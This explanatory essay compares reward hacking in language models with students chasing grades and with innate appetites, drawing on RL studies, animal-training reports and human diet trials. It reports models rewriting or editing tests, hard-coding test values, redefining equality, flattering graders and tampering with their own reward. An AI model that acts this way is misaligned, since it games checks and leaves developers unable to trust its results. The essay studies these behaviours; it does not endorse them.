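# Grade-chasing, teaching to the test and innate appetites as models of reward hacking in language models

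## Reward hacking and its two human comparisons

Reward hacking is earning a high score from a training or test signal in a way the signal's designers did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. It is now used mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers use RL to teach these models to write programs, solve mathematics problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Writers often explain reward hacking by comparing it to human behaviour. Some compare it to a student working for the grade or a school teaching to the test. Others compare it to the inborn taste for sugar, which once led people to good food and now leads them to ice cream. Both comparisons fit how reward hacking looks from outside, but they suggest rather different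 things about where it comes from and how hard it is to get rid of.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a coding example small enough to follow completely. The task, taken from the game Countdown, is to combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 10 can make 25 as 3 × 5 + 10. The model gets two files and can edit both. The file solution.py states the numbers and the target and has a blank for the expression, while test.py checks the expression and returns True if it is right. The model can pass the test by filling the blank with a correct expression. It can also pass without solving the puzzle, either by rewriting test.py to return True whatever the blank contains or by changing the target to match a result it can reach.

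Khalifa and colleagues score each attempt twice. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it does not. The true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. Training uses only the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting. An attempt counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

A proxy, then, is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, as a test score is for learning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, define the gap between the two as

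$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

where x is the task, y is the model's output, r* is the true value of that output and r̃ is its proxy score. In the Countdown puzzle an honest solution has a gap of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does an honest failure (0 − 0). A hack has a gap of −1. Since r̃ is the only one of the two quantities that training uses, nothing in the procedure steers the model away from outputs with a negative gap. The survey treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

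The grader is whatever assigns the score. In a school it is a teacher or an examination board. For a language model it may be a program (such as a set of software tests), a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. Wang and colleagues argue that all of them lose information. A model of human preferences reduces many considerations to one number, and an authoritative tone or neat formatting can raise that number. A general-purpose model used as a grader passes on its own blind spots. A program that checks only final answers gives a lucky guess the same score as a proof.

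A poor answer with a good score is not always a hack, and graders need to be told this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a language model to spot hacks in other models' answers. The model is instructed to count flattery of the grader and code written only for the listed test cases as hacks, but not any answer that genuinely does the task, even if it is mediocre or happens to suit the metric.

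### How a language model is made

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn a piece of text into a prediction of what follows. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the first stage of training, pretraining, as learning to predict what comes next in a document, such as a book, given the beginning. The weights start out random. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the training program adjusts every weight slightly after each prediction, depending on whether that weight raised or lowered the probability of the right answer, and repeats this billions of times. Since the documents include a good deal about exams, software tests and people who cheat on both, a model has already learned something about cheating before anyone rewards it.

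The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Countdown-Code used about 15,600 worked attempts written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Fine-tuning still works by imitation, making the model more likely to produce text like the examples.

RL trains the model on its own scored attempts, so it does not need examples. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make what the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely and what it did in low-scoring ones less likely. Each attempt, from task to score, is called an episode. An episode can be a single chat reply or a long stretch of reading files, editing code and running tests with one score at the end. The adjustment works the same way whether the high score came from repairing the program or from disabling the test. Anthropic's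 *persona selection model* groups fine-tuning and RL as post-training, which it describes as tweaking how the assistant responds by promoting some responses and suppressing others.

Two features of this process matter for any comparison with people. First, the reward is a number inside the training program, and it affects the model only by changing the weights. Nothing obviously corresponds to a child getting a sweet or a student opening exam results. Second, the weights stay fixed after training unless someone trains the model again. A user who scolds the model for deleting a test changes the text the model is working from, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Some products store notes between conversations, but they feed them back to the model as text.

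A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way when certain conditions hold. It can exist before those conditions occur, as a glass is fragile even if nothing has hit it. For a language model, the conditions are the text it is given, and the tendency is the probability, given its weights, that it will respond in a given way. One hack is weak evidence of a disposition to hack. Better evidence comes from observing the model across many situations, preferably unlike those it trained on.

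Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight such situations, five of which involve no coding. In one, the model handles customer service for both friendly and belligerent customers, with instructions to send each a link for rating the conversation. The measure is how much more often the model leaves out the link with belligerent customers. A model that leaves it out equally often with everyone is careless rather than gaming the ratings. Attributing a disposition in this sense doesn't imply that the model has anything like a wish for good ratings.

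### Two behaviours under one name

Nobody was training the customer service model at the time, and its score existed only in the situation described to it. Researchers call this "reward hacking", but they also use the term for what happens when a faulty reward shapes a model during RL. "Specification gaming", a common synonym, has the same ambiguity. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes using "misspecified-reward exploitation" when a model, over a course of RL, comes to score highly by a strategy that the developers would have preferred not to reward, and "task gaming" when a model cheats on a task set in a prompt.

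In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created a clean case of task gaming by altering tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written request. For example, the request might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while the test requires 7 to be classed as not prime. The prompt told the model to put the request first, so a model could pass only by cheating. Some models added a special case for the number in the test. Others edited the test file against instructions, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison came out true. GPT-5 (August 2025) passed 76% of a set of these tasks drawn from realistic software projects with many files, but only 2.9% of a comparable set of short algorithmic problems. The study trained no models. It measured how often the tested models cheated, which does not by itself explain why they did.

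The two behaviours often occur together, as when a model learns to tamper with tests during RL and keeps doing so afterwards. But each can occur without the other. A model may learn to flatter because the people or models grading it liked flattery, even when there was no test or task to cheat on. The essay also points to experiments in which task gaming arose from training on documents that only discuss reward hacking, or from training in which every outcome label was correct. It mentions speculation that well-designed RL teaches persistence, which turns into cheating when a task is too hard. If so, repairing the graders used in training would fix only part of the problem, and developers would also have to make models more likely to admit failure.

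The broad definition, getting a high score from a training or test signal, covers both. The difference still matters because we cannot tell from the rate of cheating measured in use what caused it, although Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues find that RL on reasoning tasks tends to raise that rate.

### Where the comparisons come from

The comparison with students is the older one in this literature. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a student who gets credit for correct homework and copies someone else's answers, learning nothing. They also described a simulated robot that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so the robot turned the block over instead of stacking it. They attributed the failure to the task specification and thought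 the learning algorithm had done fairly well from its designers' point of view.

The homework example is a single sentence meant to make a loophole vivid, and it does not quite match the robot example. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a more recent treatment, distinguishes a flawed score from an environment with too few constraints, though it describes the line between them as fuzzy. The Lego robot had a flawed score. In the homework example, marking by correct answers is reasonable enough, but the teacher failed to prevent copying. Countdown-Code is closer to the homework example because its test file can be edited.

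Four years later, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) opened with teaching to the test, which means fitting instruction to the expected content and form of a particular exam at the expense of a broader education. It then described academics who publish many weak papers because their careers depend on the count. A teacher who drills last year's questions breaks no rule, whereas the homework copier does and presumably knows it. The teacher's pupils may work hard and honestly, but they end up with skills that fit the exam. Grade-chasing, in which a student works for the mark instead of the learning it stands for, can also take permitted or forbidden forms.

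Both texts are now out of date on the state of the technology. The 2020 examples came largely from games and simulated robots. The 2024 study used a deliberately artificial set-up, and Anthropic made no claim about how models of the time would behave in realistic conditions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that public examples of capable models gaming realistic tasks have multiplied since late 2024.

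The best-known version of the comparison with appetite is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book draws on the history of eating to argue that superhuman AI is dangerous, a much broader subject than reward hacking. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, which required nutrition, but those ancestors had to eat long before any of them could understand what nutrition was. The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, argues that genes could connect the taste of sugar to an existing system of pleasure far more easily than they could connect that system to a concept of healthy food. The difference hardly mattered while sweet things were generally nourishing. Then people learned to manufacture food, including ice cream and sucralose, a sweetener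 that contains no energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares describes a small difference in the original environment that became a large one after a "technological upgrade".

The supplement adds animal examples, which make the idea clearer because nobody assumes that animals are strategizing. Squirrels bury nuts, plausibly without any notion of winter. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water and ignore a visible leak if an experimenter has made it silent. In each case, natural selection produced an attachment to something that used to go along with survival. Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to natural selection and think that training does the same to a model. They cite flattery as an example. Developers wanted helpfulness, but users approved of flattery, and the model developed something like an impulse to flatter.

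They also want to show that such outcomes are hard to foresee. *And it was surprisingly good* retells their example of an alien who knows that human ancestors needed fat, sugar and salt, and so predicts that humans will like bear fat with honey and salt flakes. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, takes the book's core claim to be that how a mind was shaped tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. An account of reward hacking needs only the weaker claim that training can instil an attachment to the proxy itself, which survives when the proxy no longer serves the goal. Even the supplement acknowledges that people sometimes eat against their tastes because of what they know about nutrition.

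### What a developer needs to know

The developer corresponds to the person who sets the exam in the student comparison and to evolution in the appetite comparison. Researchers disagree about which comparison fits training better. The disagreement bears on practical questions about how a disposition to hack forms, whether it persists once hacking is no longer rewarded or the tasks change, and whether further training can remove it.

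Suppose a team discovers halfway through an RL run that its model has been rewriting tests for some time. The team can repair the tests and continue training, hoping the habit fades once it is no longer rewarded. It can add a penalty for tampering, which may remove the habit or may only teach the model to tamper less visibly. Or it can return to weights saved before the tampering began, but this discards everything the model has learned since, and it also fails if the disposition was already present in the fine-tuning examples. A wrong choice affects every copy of a released model, because they all run on the same weights.

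Anthropic's 2024 experiment gave an early reason to doubt the easier remedies. Researchers rewarded a model for a series of increasingly serious cheats, beginning with political flattery, and found that it would occasionally go on to alter its own reward. After they trained the flattery away, the model tampered with its reward much less often, but it did not stop.

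## What each comparison predicts

Whether the team should expect its model's habit of rewriting tests to fade depends on the kind of process that produced it. Changing a model's weights could be more like natural selection shaping a species or more like experience shaping one person. People who debate this are mostly concerned with larger dangers than tampered tests, but experiments on reward hacking can check some of their predictions.

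### Evolution or a lifetime of learning

Quintin Pope, who writes on AI alignment, argues against the evolutionary comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and the methods for controlling it fail. Pope points out that natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up a brain, including its way of learning and the circuits that decide what feels rewarding. The brain then learns for a lifetime without further intervention from selection. When a generation dies, most of what its members learned is lost, apart from what culture passes on, and selection slightly changes the mix of genes. Pope calculates that a brain goes through about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of evolution, assuming two updates a second for 20 years.

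AI developers instead train models with gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights. It acts directly on whatever produces the behaviour, as learning during a lifetime does. Pope sees the mismatch between what selection favoured and what people want as a predictable result of the two-level arrangement, and therefore as no evidence about a process that lacks that arrangement.

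He also argues that each person starts afresh and learns from modern experience, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs on different data than one model trained on the savannah and deployed in the supermarket. On this reading, a child likes ice cream because she ate some, found it rewarding, and wanted it again. Likewise, a model that tampers with a test during RL and is rewarded for it becomes more likely to tamper again. Someone predicting what a model will do should therefore look at what its training actually rewarded.

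The two processes also differ in what they can reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety, gives an example in *Social drives 1* (2025). A genome can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for having reason to believe that an unseen spider is nearby. Inborn rewards have to start from what fairly simple sensors can detect, such as sugar rather than healthy food. A developer has more choice, and can even use a second language model to read and grade the whole answer. That grader still loses information, but the gap between its score and the developer's goal may be much smaller than the gap between sweetness and nutrition.

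Defenders of the evolutionary comparison can accept nearly all of this. They claim that selecting for an outcome doesn't necessarily produce something that aims at that outcome, and that the medium makes no difference as long as selection depends only on results. The Countdown puzzles illustrate this without biology. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60 puzzles out of 100. If it can't edit the test file, a tendency to solve puzzles and a tendency to make tests pass will both score 60, so the reward can't favour either. Which one develops depends on other things, such as what the model learned in pretraining. Now suppose the model can edit the file in 20 of the other 40 puzzles. The tendency to solve puzzles still scores 60, but the tendency to make tests pass scores 80.

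Nothing in that example depends on genes, so Pope's objection doesn't apply to it. The objection does count against using human history to estimate how often or how badly trained models will go wrong. Our species evolved once, by a process with several features that AI training lacks, and one unusual case isn't enough to estimate a rate. But people can also become attached to proxies through learning within their lifetimes. A child praised for every book she finishes may come to prefer short books. If training is like a lifetime of learning, we should still expect models to become attached to the wrong things, though perhaps in ways that are easier to trace and change.

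A model could have a slightly wrong attachment of this kind and still do the intended thing nearly everywhere. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joe Carlsmith grants that strange motivations make a system's behaviour harder to predict in new cases. But he takes some comfort from how well current systems handle inputs unlike those they trained on.

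*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests a comparison that falls between the two. A breeder, unlike nature, has a purpose and chooses which animals to keep, much as a developer chooses tasks and graders. This avoids some of Pope's objections to the evolution analogy, but the defenders' point still applies. A breeder who keeps the puppies that behave best at a weekly inspection may get dogs that behave well in general or only at inspections.

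### The appetite inside the student

Byrnes agrees with Pope about evolution. His GPT-3-era essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* proposes a different set of matches. (GPT-3 is OpenAI's 2020 language model, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) He matches the human genome to the code that engineers write to train a model, learning within a lifetime to training, and how an adult thinks and acts to the trained model. He leaves evolution out because the engineers do its work.

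However, a lifetime learner needs a source of reward. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a kind of RL in which innate drives, probably dozens of them, supply the reward. Pain counts against an action, for example, and eating when hungry counts in its favour. He uses "desire" to mean a learned idea that has come to seem good in itself because it was active just before a reward. Wanting an A in chemistry is learned, but whatever makes an A feel good may be innate.

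Byrnes's candidate is a drive he calls Approval Reward, which he describes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). It acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. I feel good if Zoe seems pleased with me and bad if she seems displeased. The response then spreads to situations where Zoe is absent and I only imagine what she would think. Byrnes uses it to explain why an 18-year-old takes a chemistry class to become a doctor 15 years later. She has never been a doctor, so past rewards for being one can't explain the effort. He claims that the motive is almost always approval felt at the time.

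That essay's argument applies easily to grades, though it isn't about them. A mark summarizes a teacher's opinion, and parents and friends react to it too. A student's grade-chasing could then come from a learned desire for marks that rests on an inborn wish for approval. Her desire for marks should weaken if the people she admires stop caring about them, but her wish for approval should remain and lead her to pursue something else, such as sport or popularity. If Byrnes is right, the two comparisons in this debate are compatible for humans, because a student who chases grades is also acting on an innate appetite.

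The brain circuit behind this account is a hypothesis. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that one circuit produces compassion, spite and the drive to feel liked or admired. The circuit needs groups of neurons that sort people into friends and enemies, but in the discussion under *Social drives 2* (2025) he says that, as far as he knows, science has not yet identified them. He also says there, with several caveats, that he generally prefers to explain personality differences within a culture by the strength of people's innate drives more than by their childhoods. If so, students under the same teacher and the same marking scheme could differ a great deal in how much they chase grades. But they could also differ because they had been rewarded differently at home, so finding such differences would do little to show which explanation is right.

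Behaviour without an audience is a harder test. *Value Internalization* (2024), a paper on learning from social reward, lists pride in work that no one is watching among the motives that need no outside reinforcement. Byrnes attributes such pride to an imagined audience. A reader objected that people feel guilty even about things they are confident nobody will discover. Byrnes replied that someone can consciously believe this and still have a bit of the gut reaction to possible discovery. He may be right, but it is difficult to think of an observation that would rule out an imagined audience.

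Byrnes doesn't expect ordinary RL to give a machine this kind of pride. If somebody secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, he thinks the robot would acquire something like a desire to be noticed following the rules, and would be ruthless and deceptive underneath. Language models are a less clear case because they have learned from human writing, and Byrnes thinks they show some approval-seeking by imitation. He takes no position on whether it will hold up as they become more powerful. For reward hacking, this means a model might please its graders because RL rewarded it for doing so, or because it imitates people who try to please theirs.

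### What fixed weights change

People keep learning while they act. Byrnes argues that a desire lasts only as long as it captures a real pattern in what the brain finds rewarding. Someone who returns to an activity they used to like and finds it miserable might try it once more, but probably not ten more times. Desires keep updating this way into adulthood. He accepts that some learning in the brain stops after a training period, as when young birds imprint on a parent, but he doesn't think desires work that way.

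A language model in use has nothing equivalent, because its weights are fixed. It holds what it takes in during a conversation in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing the text. Byrnes gives the example of a learner who knows that demand curves usually slope down and then reads many studies finding that a minimum wage doesn't cause unemployment. A person reconciles the two in the same way whether she is studying or answering a question, and she can build on the result afterwards. GPT-3 had one process for updating its weights in training and another for working through text in use, and only the first changed the model permanently.

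Suppose a coding model deletes a failing test for each of a thousand customers, and they all complain. Without retraining, the next customer still gets the same model. A student whose cheating had failed a thousand times would have given up long before. In this respect the model's habit is like an appetite, since a sweetener still tastes sweet to someone who knows it contains no energy.

But a taste for sugar persists in someone who is still learning, because the inborn circuit continues to reward each mouthful. The model's habit persists because the learning has stopped. It would persist whether it had come from something like a student's experience or something like an inherited drive, so we can't judge from its persistence in use which comparison is right.

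Unlike Byrnes, some defenders of the evolutionary comparison match the whole of training to evolutionary history and a single conversation to a lifetime. This fits a released model with fixed weights fairly well. Further training then counts as more generations of selection, except that a developer can choose the tasks and rewards and can change the model far faster than any species evolves.

Further training is where a habit can change. In one common form of RL, the model makes several attempts at the same task and the training program compares each score with the average:

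$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, y for an attempt at task x, R for the attempt's score and R̄ for the group's average score. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The update makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

A model makes four attempts at a hard puzzle. One tampers with the test and the other three fail honestly. With the faulty test, the tampering scores 1 against an average of 0.25, so it gets a push of +0.75. The developer then repairs the test. If one honest attempt now succeeds, the tampering scores 0 against an average of 0.25 and gets a push of −0.25. But if all four attempts fail, every score equals the average and the puzzle has no effect on the habit of tampering. Merely withdrawing the reward therefore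 weakens a hack only where the model tries it and another attempt scores higher. On tasks too hard to solve honestly, where a hack can raise the score most, the habit may survive long training with sound tests.

### Where the predictions differ

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that their central argument isn't rooted in evidence. Their forecast that training will produce surprises is hard to test. Both the appetite comparison and the student comparison need a more definite form before they can be tested.

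In the predictions below, the student comparison treats hacking as a learned desire for grades that depends on expecting someone to award them. The appetite comparison treats it as an attachment to something that accompanied the intended result in training, such as a passing test, and that now attracts the model without any outside reward. In rows marked "Same", both comparisons predict the same thing, so the evidence can't help choose between them.

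| Condition | Student comparison | Appetite comparison | Does a result separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking is easy | More hacking, because students copy when copying works | More hacking, because people eat sweets when sweets are at hand | Same |
| Training rewarded hacks | More hacking later, because success strengthens a habit | More hacking later, because selection keeps whatever scored well | Same |
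| Training never rewarded a hack | Little hacking, because cheating has never paid | Hacking at the first good chance, because the attachment can form while honest work earns the score | Partly |
| No grader seems to be present | Hacking stops, because nobody will award a mark | Hacking continues, because people also eat ice cream alone | Yes |
| Reward stops while the weights are fixed | Hacking continues, because the model can't unlearn anything | Hacking continues, for the same reason | Same |
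| Reward stops during further training | Hacking fades, because a desire that no longer predicts reward dies out | Hacking lasts, because the attachment doesn't rely on outside reward | Yes |
| Retraining penalises hacks; tasks are similar | Less hacking, because the marking has changed | Less hacking, because people can learn to restrain an appetite | Same |
| Retraining penalises hacks; tasks are unfamiliar | Hacking stays low if the new marking seems to apply | Hacking returns, because the restraint belongs to the old setting | Partly |
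| The model has permission to hack here | At least as much hacking, because nobody will disapprove | At least as much hacking, because there is no call for restraint | Same |
| The model had permission in training but not now | Less hacking, because using an allowed shortcut isn't practice in cheating | As much hacking as without the permission, because permission doesn't change a taste | Yes |

The row on training that never rewarded a hack is only partly decisive, because a student who has learned to prize her marks but has never cheated might still do so when an exam goes badly and the answers are within reach. Hacking after clean training would therefore count against the simplest version of the student comparison, in which every cheat repeats an earlier success, but not against every version. A complete absence of hacking, even with easy chances available, would be hard to explain under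 the appetite comparison.

A test of how a model behaves without a grader has to account for the visible test file, which might act on the model as a sweet taste acts on a person. The model would then hack whenever tests were present and seem to be pursuing the grade. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by leaving the test file in place and credibly telling the model that nobody will run it. The model should stop tampering if the student comparison is right, and continue if the appetite comparison is. Zhong and colleagues' contradictory tests can't settle this, since their benchmark always included a test to pass. Byrnes's imagined audience makes the prediction less clear for people, who might keep working for approval even when no one is there to give it. The same could be true of a model that imitates them.

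The two rows on further training need similar care. Hacking may survive sound tests because the attachment is deep, or only because every attempt at the hard tasks scored zero, which gave training no signal to change the weights. The experimenter has to check that the model was still trying the hack and that other attempts scored higher. With penalties, a student may learn that this teacher catches tampering and try it again with a careless one. Renewed hacking by a retrained model in unfamiliar tasks therefore points towards an appetite only if the new setting looks just as strict as the old one.

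In the student comparison, cheating may feel bad because other people would disapprove. An instruction that allows the shortcut would then remove the bad feeling, and a student who took it wouldn't have learned to ignore her conscience. Developers use a version of this called inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, so that the behaviour carries over less to other settings. If this works, it is evidence against a fixed appetite, but not strong evidence for anything like a conscience, because training may simply have tied the hack to the words that permitted it.

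Byrnes's view doesn't need its own column because it assigns the two existing ones to different layers. A particular trick, such as rewriting a test, should behave like the student's learned desire and fade when it is no longer rewarded. A wish to please the grader, if a model has anything of the kind, should behave more like the appetite and show up in other behavior. A developer who has trained away the tampering would therefore want to check whether flattery has increased.

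## Innate appetites and how far they can change

The appetite comparison assumes that some preferences form without teaching and survive attempts to change them. Research on taste supports the first assumption fairly well, but some tastes resist change more than others.

The liking for sweetness is the standard example of an innate appetite. Čad, Mars and colleagues (2025) call it innate in *The Sweet Tooth Trial*, and the classic evidence comes from Jacob Steiner's studies of how newborns react to sweet tastes. A newborn has had almost no chance to learn that sugar provides energy, or that anyone is pleased to see her eat it. Some early learning is still possible. Čad and colleagues mention that sweet tastes in the womb and in early childhood may help to establish the liking, but they also cite a study of infants up to 12 months old that found no link between the infants' exposure to sweetness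 and how much they liked it.

An innate liking can also vary a good deal between people. When Čad and colleagues screened adults for their trial, some tasted a strong sugar solution and rated it 34 or lower on a scale from 0 to 100. Such a rating doesn't show whether the person's liking was weaker from birth or declined later.

### Trained animals that went back to instinct

Inborn behaviour can displace the behaviour that training rewards. Keller and Marian Breland trained animals with food rewards for zoos, shop displays and television commercials, working with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species over 14 years. Their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes cases where the training broke down.

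In one of them, a pig had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank several feet away and earned food for every four or five coins it deposited. Pigs learned this quickly and at first did it eagerly. But over weeks or months, pig after pig started dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with its snout and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. The Brelands wondered whether the pigs weren't hungry enough, but making them hungrier made the problem worse.

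Similarly, a raccoon learned to put one coin in a metal box, though it was reluctant to let go. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, much as it might clean a crayfish. About a fifth of the chickens trained to peck plastic capsules off a slide instead dragged them into the cage and pounded them on the floor, which earned them nothing. The Brelands called this instinctive drift. They thought that when a trained action is close to a strong instinct, such as a way of getting food, the animal's behaviour gradually shifts towards the instinct, even if this delays or prevents the reward.

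These are trainers' reports, and the Brelands give no comparison groups and few counts. They say they picked their examples more or less at random from many failures. They also accept that ordinary conditioning might explain one of their cases, a chicken that scratched at a platform when it only had to stand there. The pigs are harder to explain that way, because they lost food by rooting and the rooting got worse with practice.

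Learning probably contributed to the drift as well. The pigs began rooting at the coins only after many trials in which handling coins had led to food. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, describe how a signal that regularly comes before food can become attractive in itself, so that animals approach it and sometimes try to eat it. The wooden coins may have become signals of this kind, in which case the pigs had learned to direct their inborn rooting at the coins.

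This differs from reward hacking because a pig that plays with its coins loses reward, whereas a model that rewrites a test gains it. The Brelands' cases show that an inborn tendency can persist even when it reduces reward, not that animals are born to exploit faulty rewards. The nearest equivalent in a language model would be a habit from pretraining that kept coming back during RL even though it lowered the score.

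### Wanting what the body lacks

An appetite can also exist for a long time without showing in behavior. Robinson and Berridge demonstrated this in 12 rats with a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then salt water flowed into the rat's mouth through a tube. A second lever, on the opposite side, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

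The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as though it is short of sodium. The rats had never been short of it before. The next day the levers came out again, this time without any salt or sugar water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. When the researchers tested the rats again several days later, after their sodium had returned to normal, the rats had partly gone back to avoiding the salt lever.

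None of the rats had ever tasted salt that strong and found it good, so they could not have been repeating something that had paid off before. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a model in which a signal's pull depends on both past learning and the present state of the body. Leaving out a term for later events, the model is

$$\tilde{V} = r + \log \kappa$$

where r is the value the animal has learned and κ is the effect of its current state. In the state in which the animal was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. Suppose the learned value is −2 and a shortage of salt raises κ to 100. With natural logarithms the pull becomes −2 + 4.6 = 2.6, and the rat approaches. If value came only from past outcomes, the rat would first have to taste the salt again, probably several times, and find it pleasant.

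The result has limits. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, rats newly short of salt did not choose actions that had previously produced it until they had tasted it again while short of it. The effect may therefore require a distinctive signal like the lever. Training with the sugar lever may also have made the rats more likely to find levers attractive. And salt could be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* also found that sodium-depleted rats licked eagerly at a salty solution they would normally avoid, but notes that no other food is known to switch between punishment and reward in this way. Milder changes are common, however. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of food being more pleasant when we are hungry and warmth when we are cold.

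These rats were already disposed to seek strong salt during training, but the conditions that trigger the appetite had not yet occurred, so anyone who watched them only then would have concluded that they didn't have it. Similarly, a language model that doesn't hack in a few tests under one set of conditions may still be disposed to hack under others.

### What months on a different diet change

Diet studies are the closest thing to retraining a human appetite. They measure liking (how pleasant a taste is), perceived intensity (how strong it seems) and consumption (how much of it people eat). These are easily confused, but each can change while the others stay the same.

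The appetite for salt changes the most. *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman, 1982) studied young adults who ate a low-sodium diet for five months and tasted salted solutions, soups and crackers before and during it. The amount of salt they found most pleasant in soup and crackers fell, but it did not fall in a control group that ate as usual. Crackers also began to taste saltier to the dieters. *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986) followed adults for a year. Those on a low-sodium diet salted a cream soup to their own taste, to 0.72% salt at the start and 0.33% by week 24. They also came to rate very salty soup as less pleasant and soup with little salt as more pleasant.

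People also seem to make little effort to replace salt removed from their food. In *Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage* (Beauchamp and colleagues, 1987), researchers fed 11 students at a research centre for about three months and cut the salt in their meals from roughly 8 grams a day to roughly 4. Each student had a saltshaker and did not know that the researchers were tracking its use. The students replaced less than 20% of the missing salt. The sample is small, but the students' behaviour fits the ratings in the two longer studies.

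So a salt appetite with a clear biological basis can still have an adjustable target. The people in the 1986 study still liked salt, since they added some to their soup, but the amount they wanted had changed. Their condition was very different from that of Robinson and Berridge's rats, because their diets were low in sodium by ordinary standards but weren't designed to produce a deficiency.

Sugar gives a different result. In *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity*, Wise, Nattress and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 16 adults to replace 40% of their calories from simple sugars with fats, proteins and complex carbohydrates for three months. Another 17 kept their usual sugar intake. Every month both groups rated vanilla puddings and raspberry drinks of different sweetness. By the third month of the diet, the low-sugar group rated the puddings about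 40% sweeter than the control group did. The effect on the drinks was weaker. But the groups did not differ in how pleasant they found the puddings and drinks.

The participants could then eat whatever they liked for a month. According to Nutrition Insight's *low sugar diet does not change preferred level of sweetness*, those who had cut down on sugar soon went back to their earlier intake, and their intensity ratings went back too. The study could easily have missed a modest change in liking, since only 13 people in the low-sugar group completed the key parts. PepsiCo paid for some of the research and employed two of the researchers.

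Čad and colleagues ran a much larger test. They assigned 180 Dutch adults to three diets for six months and supplied about half of each person's food. Of the supplied items, 7% tasted sweet in the low-exposure group, 35% in the regular group and 80% in the high group. The sweetness came from sugar, low-calorie sweeteners, fruit and dairy. The participants believed the study was about food colour, taste and texture, except for 17 who worked out its real purpose.

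At each of six visits, participants tasted three familiar and three unfamiliar products, including lemonades, custards and cakes, at five levels of sweetness. After six months, the groups hadn't diverged in how much they liked any level or how sweet it seemed. They also ate similar shares of sweet food at a breakfast where they could choose freely. Once the researchers stopped supplying food, the low and high groups both returned to getting around 20% of their energy from sweet foods.

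The diets differed less than the researchers had planned. They had hoped the high group would get 40–45% of its energy from sweet foods, but it reported only 27%, compared with 14.3% in the low group. Čad and colleagues think this suggests that people seek a certain balance of sweetness and resist being pushed above it. The trial therefore tested a fairly moderate change, so we can't infer from it what a much stricter diet would do. Several food, drink and sweetener companies helped pay for the trial, but an independent steering committee of scientists oversaw it and the companies' advice was not binding.

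Some other studies find changes in liking for sweet things, mostly for products similar to those people have been eating or drinking. *Taste Plasticity in Nutrition and Health* (2025), a review, describes a six-month trial with Americans who regularly drank full-sugar soft drinks. Those who kept drinking them came to like less sweet drinks less, while those who switched to less sweet versions liked them as much as before. Mexican participants showed no such difference. Čad and colleagues mention two more studies that found changes in liking, but point out that the test drinks closely resembled those used in the intervention. People may learn to like a particular drink at a particular sweetness while their general liking for sweet tastes hardly changes.

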